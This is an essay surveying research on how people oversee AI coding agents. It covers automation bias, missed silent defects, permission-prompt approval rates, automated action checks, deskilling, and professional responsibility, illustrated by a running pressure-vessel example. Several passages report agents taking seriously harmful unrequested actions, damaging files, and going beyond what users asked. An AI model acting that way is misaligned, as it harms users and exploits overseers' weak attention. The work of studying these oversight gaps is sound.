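Psychologists studied these lapses in cockpits and control rooms long before coding agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle.

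Automation complacency means monitoring a system poorly because it usually works. In a 2005 simulation, air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed to warn them of a conflict near the end, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

Automation bias and complacency overlap, and some researchers treat them as one phenomenon, but they would lead the engineer astray in different ways. With automation bias, she would give too little weight to an inspection report on her desk that records bad thinning in tank 14, and believe the program's "pass" anyway. With complacency, she would never open the report because the agent's last ten programs were right, so she would need a reason to look.

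Practice does not eliminate complacency, and experts become complacent too. Complacency falls sharply when a system's reliability varies over time, but this finding is of little use to developers who want their agents to be consistently good.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well people catch defects without being alerted to them. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python, the language used in the experiment, and each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. A brief listed the requirements for each task. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

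The researchers controlled what the agent delivered in each of the six tasks. In two tasks, its first version was correct. In two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, either breaking a less obvious requirement or failing on an unusual input. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did another of each kind. The order of the kinds varied between participants.

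Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second), so participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

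Skill in Python made a difference.

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough than others, and they caught no more defects. The top and bottom rows of the table are 2 defects out of 12 and 8 out of 14, so the direction of the gap is believable but its size is very uncertain. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a novice's confidence deserves particular suspicion.

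### Where the checks went wrong

Few participants simply waved the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
| --- | --- |
| All tasks with a usable outcome | 71 |
| Some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
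| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.

The biggest drop is between participants who checked at all and those who checked for the right thing. In 23 tasks, participants did something generic, such as rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to "check" its own code. One program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither the example in the brief nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it at once, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, the engineer would find nothing wrong if she recomputed only water tanks by hand.

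In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but did not realize what it meant. This looks like automation bias, although they may have misread the output.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks that they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success. Participants must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so a long review is only weak evidence that they checked carefully.

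Participants fixed 28 per cent of defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they tended to aim them better and were more likely to recognise a defect. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had got right made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Nobody hints at traps at work, so there is good reason to doubt that the second-round figure applies there.

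Four of the agent's six first versions were wrong, and errors this common were probably also easier to detect. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would have checked serious work harder. The average also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75 per cent of them in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. The engineer therefore can't use the 39 per cent as d in her own calculations, because she might catch nearly every error about corrosion and almost none about how the program rounds its numbers.

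### Does a visible failure restore attention?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure prompts people to look harder and that a single success can undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the group with the intervening task had only six people.

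Even that may be too generous. If we treat the 11 tasks as independent, a result of 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39 per cent of the time. If a failure raises attention and the effect then wears off, the rate should return to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent. The difference between the two groups remained after adjustment for task difficulty. Either a success after a failure leaves people less attentive than they were at the start, which would be a striking finding, or chance produced much of the gap.

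### Approving an agent's actions

Agents also ask for approval while they work. In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one action, such as running a command, before taking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

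Someone who approves 97 per cent of commands may still be a careful reviewer, because if only one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. To measure attention, Anthropic needed prompts that people ought to reject. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each tester's choice, and Anthropic compared it with the result of an automated check, in which a model reviews each action.

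| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6 per cent. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Complacency, boredom or eagerness to finish could each explain this decline.

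Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its product's default instead of manual approval. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the check blocks harmless commands. The comparison is incomplete without one, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent of the dangerous commands. The check covers destructive or irreversible actions and would not catch a missing corrosion allowance. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

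Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This supports the result from the testers, but not strongly, because a model graded the harm and the check was optional at the time, so the two groups may have had different kinds of users and tasks.

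Permission prompts often give people little information about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who approves "python3 setup.py" has allowed the agent to run whatever that script contains. Of the paper's 290 reports of file damage by agents, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking permission, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers can't measure how often approval works.

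### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked developers how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About half, 105 of 202, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of those 105, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference.

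The 61 per cent figure makes developers seem more careless than they were, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of the whole sample who did so ranged from 21 per cent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 per cent, for using the internet or outside services. Quick approval can also be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless.

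More worryingly, developers who knew of the dangers were not more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. How often and how long they had used agents did not explain the difference. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

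Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including commands that delete things or need special privileges. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious developers may also be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place.

These percentages may not hold for developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 for finishing implausibly fast and others for incomplete answers, duplicates or failed attention checks. Nearly two thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and all the data on their habits were self-reported. These problems affect the comparison between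 code and actions less, because the same people answered both questions.

The survey also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Two thirds wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59 per cent wanted at least one of three other things: to see what the agent does and why (35 per cent), to limit what it can touch (34 per cent), or to undo its mistakes (19 per cent). One respondent would happily grant broad freedom if the agent could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". In the checking rule, a more reliable agent lowers p, a visible record of its actions raises d, and limits and an undo button reduce L, the loss from a missed mistake.

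### Oversight before, during and after the work

Approving actions and reviewing results are only part of what people do to keep an agent on course. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight work among the developers they interviewed:

- A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- Co-planning means drafting a plan with the agent, splitting the job into small parts and sometimes writing the crucial lines oneself.
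- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's log or reasoning and stepping in when it strays.
- Post hoc review means reading, testing and correcting the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Their tasks were mostly small and quick, and those who tried to redirect an agent midway found that doing so was unreliable; one preferred to stop the agent and start again. In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Tasks may have grown longer since the interviews in the summer of 2025, making watching more worthwhile, or people may overstate how closely they watch.

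Many developers planned carefully so that they would have less to review and repair later, but they also took shortcuts in the review. Some treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. Others deferred to the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their answers matched. For the vessel program, two agents could easily give the same wrong thickness, since neither would have information about the corrosion allowance.

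Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary because the work is too fast and complex to inspect in full. That is fair, but the shortcuts carry different risks. Developers who rely on passing tests will miss silent defects, which don't make any test fail. The interviews aren't enough to estimate how common each shortcut is, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers and all regularly used agents.

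### Do people who trust an assistant check it less?

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users and found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. If complacency comes from trust, the two ratings should be negatively correlated. The correlation was 0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Without five participants who had given the same rating to every statement, it was −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04), which is compatible with a stronger negative correlation.

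Pyae argues that frequent users check routinely, however much they trust the assistant, and some participants described this habit. But comparing different people is a poor way to test what happens when one person's trust grows. In the Python experiment, for example, participants who generally rated themselves as thorough did not behave more thoroughly than those who gave themselves lower ratings. But participants had typically spent longer on a task when they rated their thoroughness on it higher than usual. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught.

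Trust could follow the same pattern. As a naturally cautious user comes to trust the assistant, she may check its work less than she did a month ago but still more than other users do. The interviewee who became "mindless" once the system had proved reliable described this kind of change. Pyae's survey could not have detected it because each person answered only once.

The participants were also mostly students in technical subjects, and each measure was based on a single question about their own behaviour. Two thirds said they double-checked, but we can't tell from that whether they found any mistakes. In the Python experiment, participants did extra checks on more than 90 per cent of the silent-defect tasks and still missed most of the defects.

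### Is human approval mostly ceremonial?

One could conclude from these findings that human approval is largely a formality, in which people click "yes" and take the blame later. The tester study is the best evidence for that view. The 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence because most commands are harmless. The careful code reviewers who approved actions without close review are somewhat stronger evidence.

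A kinder reading is that people review well when they can understand what they are approving, and that single commands are the wrong thing to ask them about. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans fits this reading, as does the closer attention of developers who inspect diffs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It finds that people do consider an action's risk, its scope and whether it fits the task, and look harder when more is at stake. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

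But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of something new, so a rejection doesn't always mean she caught a mistake. Anthropic's figures don't show how often users catch faulty plans, because it planted dangerous commands but no faulty plans.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also raises doubts about the kinder reading. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences described in plain language: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something,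 and accessing private information.

The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day, and they often approved the action. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

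So asking people to think about consequences beforehand did not make them stricter. Judging from Yan's counts, though, the people who judged every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, so it is hard to see their approval as a mere formality. They had only 18 prompts to answer, each describing the action in lay terms, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had already seen 50 or more. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Participants may also have welcomed some actions that the original request did not mention, in which case approving them was not a mistake.

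Human approval is closest to a formality when people judge routine commands late in a long session. Most participants who reviewed finished code did make an honest effort, but they lacked a good idea of what might be wrong. Better prompts can direct people's attention but can't give them that knowledge. If the agent's plan for the vessel program had included the line "minimum thickness = pr/S", the engineer could have noticed the missing corrosion allowance in seconds, while a novice could have studied the line at length and still approved it.

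## Does relying on the assistant weaken the skills needed to direct and check it?

The engineer can notice a missing corrosion allowance in one line of a plan because she has worked out many wall thicknesses herself. If an agent does such work from now on, she may get worse at noticing, and the graduates who join her firm may never learn to. The worry rests on a short argument:

1. An assistant needs a competent person to direct it and evaluate its work.
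2. People become competent, and stay competent, through practice.
3. Relying on the assistant takes away practice.
4. So reliance can erode the competence that makes it safe to rely on the assistant.

Some evidence supports the claim that assistants need competent people. Users who knew their subject succeeded more often with agents, and better Python programmers fixed more silent defects. Hardly anyone doubts that practice builds skill. The claim that reliance takes away useful practice is weaker, because an assistant might remove only the practice that nobody needs.

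The argument also treats three different problems as one. A graduate who has always had an agent may never learn to calculate a wall thickness. An engineer who could do it ten years ago may have forgotten how. A colleague may still know how but choose not to make the effort. All three would miss the same error. Teaching would help the graduate and refresher practice would help the engineer, but neither would do much for the colleague who isn't trying.

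### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument is much older than AI assistants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed to watch the computers and step in when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators were unreliable automated whatever they could and left the operators with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which were often the hard ones.

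Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that such skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may become a beginner again after a long time watching an automated process. Operators also take over only when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades without use, and people build it only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

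She also described a problem that does not take years to develop. An operator controlling a plant keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and will probably do next. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has only been watching lacks it, and has to act on very little information in an emergency. Later researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who takes no part in controlling a system is slow to notice that it has gone wrong and badly prepared to step in.

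The engineer can keep all her skills and still not know what the agent has done. Suppose the agent works on the vessel program for two hours and decides to treat empty pressure cells as zero. She opens the finished program without knowing this. To find out, she needs to spend time with this particular program, and more practice with wall thicknesses would not help.

Bainbridge pointed out that a firm installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more factors into account than the operator can, and does so faster, he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for the vessel program, because the engineer can take an afternoon to recompute a vessel, whereas Bainbridge's operators had seconds or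 minutes to act. But like them, she needs knowledge that only practice maintains.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was unrealistic. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted the training to cover general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. In her five-page paper, she reasoned from earlier studies and experience of industry, and did not measure how quickly skills fade.

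### What learners fail to learn

The best evidence comes from people who were learning something new. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on mathematics with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost, it ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey. Some students practised with an assistant that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and the rest without AI.

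During practice, the ordinary assistant raised grades by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the assistants away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI, roughly the difference between 60 marks and 50. The safeguards in the tutoring version largely removed this harm, but that is a much smaller benefit than a teacher might expect from the 127 per cent gain. Grades earned with an assistant are therefore a poor guide to what a student has learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

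In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that was able to write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

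The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the group without it. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore one from the other group about 70 per cent of the time. With only 52 people, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The assistant did not save a detectable amount of time on average, although all its users finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

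The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin credit the no-AI group's better scores to resolving those errors. This explanation fits Bainbridge's view of how knowledge develops, but they didn't vary the number of errors, so they haven't shown that errors caused the difference in scores.

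They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 users of the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handed over all the code writing | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
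| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent, about as high as the group without AI, though the 86 per cent figure comes from only two people. The other twelve averaged 33 per cent. These averages don't show that asking the right questions removes the harm, because participants chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been people who would do well on any quiz. The comparison with the group without AI also sets the better half of one group against the whole of the other, which must have had weak scorers too.

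More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the experiment shows that experienced people can fail to learn a new skill, but not that they lose skills they already have. Participants were also paid a flat fee, told to work as fast as they could, and would probably never need Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than their chat assistant because agents require even less from the user. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

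*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so this association is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. But participants also asked more often when asking had less of a downside, which is worrying if help is always one keystroke away.

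### Assistance that helps people learn

Some experiments, however, have found that AI help can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The group with ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for the group without help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints was not statistically significant. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students in which rules barred the AI from giving answers, and credits this kind of design with helping the students manage their own learning.

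These results don't contradict the school experiment in Turkey, where changing the instructions given to the same underlying model removed most of the harm. An assistant can teach if it leaves the learner to do the thinking she is supposed to learn. At work, though, people usually want the answer. The engineer asked for a program, so she is closer to the students who used the ordinary assistant. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers valued AI for widening their skills quickly, but some said that using it to build a new technology into a project left them with only a superficial understanding of that technology.

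All these experiments are short, and skills take years to form. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce limits on AI use, so two users with the same results may differ greatly in skill. Yao therefore linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the explanation that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practice. This is observational evidence about ambitious young programmers, and other explanations could fit it, but it suggests that AI can either strengthen or weaken people's skills.

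No one yet knows how common each direction is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover millions of people without showing what any of them could do alone. The paper states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Do experienced people lose skills they already had?

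The evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can point out suspected growths on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' performance declines after they have used such tools. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

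A fall of that size matters to patients, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. A change in the season or the mix of patients could have contributed, especially if doctors tended to use the software on particular kinds of patient. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may have kept their ability to spot adenomas but made less effort to search carefully once they were used to the software's help.

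Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
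| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI than before, but once it was removed, their results were not detectably different from their original ones. However, they were still gaining experience during the roughly two years before the final phase, without AI, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

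The result for the experienced doctors is more direct evidence about loss of skill, but it offers limited reassurance. The software had not improved their detection, so they may have paid little attention to it and relied on it very little. The statistical uncertainty also allows for a change from 28.3 per cent to anywhere between about 23 and 31 per cent. The trial therefore makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points, slightly less than the 6-point fall in Poland.

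Applying these findings to experienced engineers requires extrapolation. Searching a video for polyps is a fast visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, whereas working out which loads and corrosion a tank must withstand is slow reasoning, and the engineer can look things up. The measured harm to learners is good reason to expect that she will understand a new design code less well if an agent applies it for her from the first day. The idea that she would forget a code she has used for fifteen years is a guess that still rests in large part on Bainbridge's reasoning.

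### Choosing to spend less effort

People can also stop using a skill they still have. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly for examples of that use. The participants gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in about 60 per cent of them.

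Critical thinking was less common when people were confident that the AI could do the task. With each step up a five-point confidence scale, the odds roughly halved, so a 60 per cent chance of critical thinking would fall to about 43 per cent. Critical thinking was more common when people were confident in their own ability, with the odds rising by about 30 per cent per step. These are correlations, and people may simply think less about easy tasks, which they would also expect the AI to do well.

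For most kinds of thinking, about 70 to 80 per cent of answers said that AI had reduced the effort. For evaluation, meaning judging quality, 55 per cent said it took less effort with AI and 16 per cent said it took more. The survey did not measure skill, so these figures do not show a loss of ability. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort may mean that people did the same thinking with better support. The reasons people gave for thinking critically or not are more informative. A sales representative with a daily quota said he had little time to think about the results. Only 13 of the 319 mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically, compared with 116 who wanted to avoid a bad outcome.

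Lower effort may carry over to work without the assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that would give the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. People who had used the assistant did worse on these problems and gave up more readily. The researchers treat skipping a problem as a sign of low motivation because wrong answers carried no penalty, but some people surely skipped problems they had no idea how to solve. The results may also reflect brief annoyance at losing a helpful tool rather than a lasting change.

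Checking less can erode an engineer's skill, even if each decision to skip a check is sensible. In the earlier example of the checking rule, a hand calculation cost 200 dollars and was worth 390 dollars because it caught 40 per cent of defects. Suppose that a year of skipped checks lowers this rate to 20 per cent. The check is now worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 19,500 = 195 dollars, less than it costs, so by the rule she should stop checking, and her skill will fade further. Her expected cost per program has risen from 810 to 1,000 dollars.

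The rule is wrong here because it is based only on the defects that a check finds in one program and leaves out the practice that the check provides for later ones. If she uses 20 programs a year, keeping her detection rate at 40 per cent is worth 20 × 190 = 3,800 dollars a year. She would benefit from practice as long as she spent less than that on it. These figures are invented, and the problem could be urgent or trivial depending on how fast such a skill really fades.

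### Which skills can the engineer do without?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Lee and colleagues mention that arithmetic teachers once objected to calculators, but few people now think an engineer must be quick at long division to design a safe bridge. On this view, the engineer should let the agent do any work that doesn't exercise the skills she needs to direct and evaluate it, and spend the time she saves on those skills.

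Shen and Tamkin accept part of this reply. They expect remembering the exact commands of a programming language to matter less as AI writes more code, and left code writing out of their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to oversee an AI's code. The lower scores in their experiment were therefore in skills that people must keep, according to the reply.

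The engineer with the pressure vessels, however, doesn't oversee her agent by reading its code. The skills she needs are different.

| Skill | Use in directing or checking the program | Effect of delegating the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python | None | None, as she never learned it |
| Arithmetic by hand | None, as she has a calculator | None |
| Applying t = pr/S to a vessel | Recomputing a sample of results | Less practice |
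| Knowing what the formula leaves out | Noticing that acid service needs an allowance | Less practice |
| A feel for plausible thicknesses | Spotting a strange figure among several hundred | Less practice |
| Knowing the plant | Supplying the 3 mm, and knowing which tanks hold acid | Little, if she still walks round it |

She therefore loses nothing by delegating the programming, and a firm that made her learn Python to preserve her skills would be wasting her time. Being able to read code would still help someone at the firm find errors that a sample of hand calculations misses, such as a fault that affects only one unusual vessel shape.

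The calculator argument is weaker for the middle rows. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and it computes exactly what its user types. She still chooses the formula, so she keeps practising that choice. The agent chooses the formula too, which takes over some of the judgement she needs to check its work. She may have built that judgement through calculations that now look like drudgery. Someone who works out fifty wall thicknesses by hand deals with corrosion allowances many times, but may never see one while reading fifty lists of passes.

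Better agents would change the table. If an agent reliably asks which allowance applies to each tank in acid service, the engineer no longer has to notice the gap and only has to know where to find the figure. The agent would then need a less competent director, so losing some of her skills would matter less. But she could safely let those skills go only after someone had confirmed that the agent asks reliably, which takes people who know what it should ask.

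Her skill may last until she retires, since she had years of practice before the agent arrived. A graduate who joins the firm next year is in the position of Bainbridge's later generation of operators. He will know t = pr/S from university, but unless the firm has him calculate some vessels himself and then shows him what he left out, he may approve the agent's list of passes for years without learning why the 8 mm tank should not be on it.

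## Who is responsible when the result is wrong?

Suppose nobody notices the missing corrosion allowance. The plant keeps the 8 mm tank in service, the acid eats into its wall, and the tank leaks. People will ask who was responsible, which can mean four different things.

| Question | Answer for the leaking tank |
| --- | --- |
| Who made the choice that led to the error? | The agent used t = pr/S with no allowance, after the engineer sent it a request that didn't mention one |
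| Who had a duty to check the work? | The engineer, and any colleague her firm assigned to review it |
| Who must explain what happened? | The engineer, to the plant's owner and to the board that licenses her |
| Who gets the blame or pays? | The engineer may lose her licence, and her firm or its insurer may pay for the damage |

When an engineer does a calculation by hand, she is responsible for it in most senses. When an AI agent does it, different parties can be responsible in different senses. The agent can choose the formula, but it has no professional licence to lose. An insurer pays for errors it had no chance to find, and people generally accept this because it took a premium to cover them. The engineer may have a duty to check the agent's program but not deserve blame if an error in it causes a leak, since she may have checked it as well as anyone could.

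### Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer who has strong technical skills but is less confident as a writer. Client W wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans and specifications for changes to the site's infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired, so Engineer A used AI for both the report and the design documents.

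For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information into the AI software and refined the prompts until it produced a draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, changed some of the wording and applied a seal, the stamp a licensed engineer uses to certify a document. For the plans, Engineer A used the drafting tool for the first time, gave its output only a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site.

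Client W thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The Board answered three questions.

| Question | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? | Partly. The check was good enough, but Engineer A shared the client's private information without permission and left out required technical citations |
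| Was it ethical to use AI-assisted tools for the plans, given the high-level review? | Using the tools was acceptable, but sealing and delivering the plans without "responsible charge" of the work was unethical |
| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it, but engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant part |

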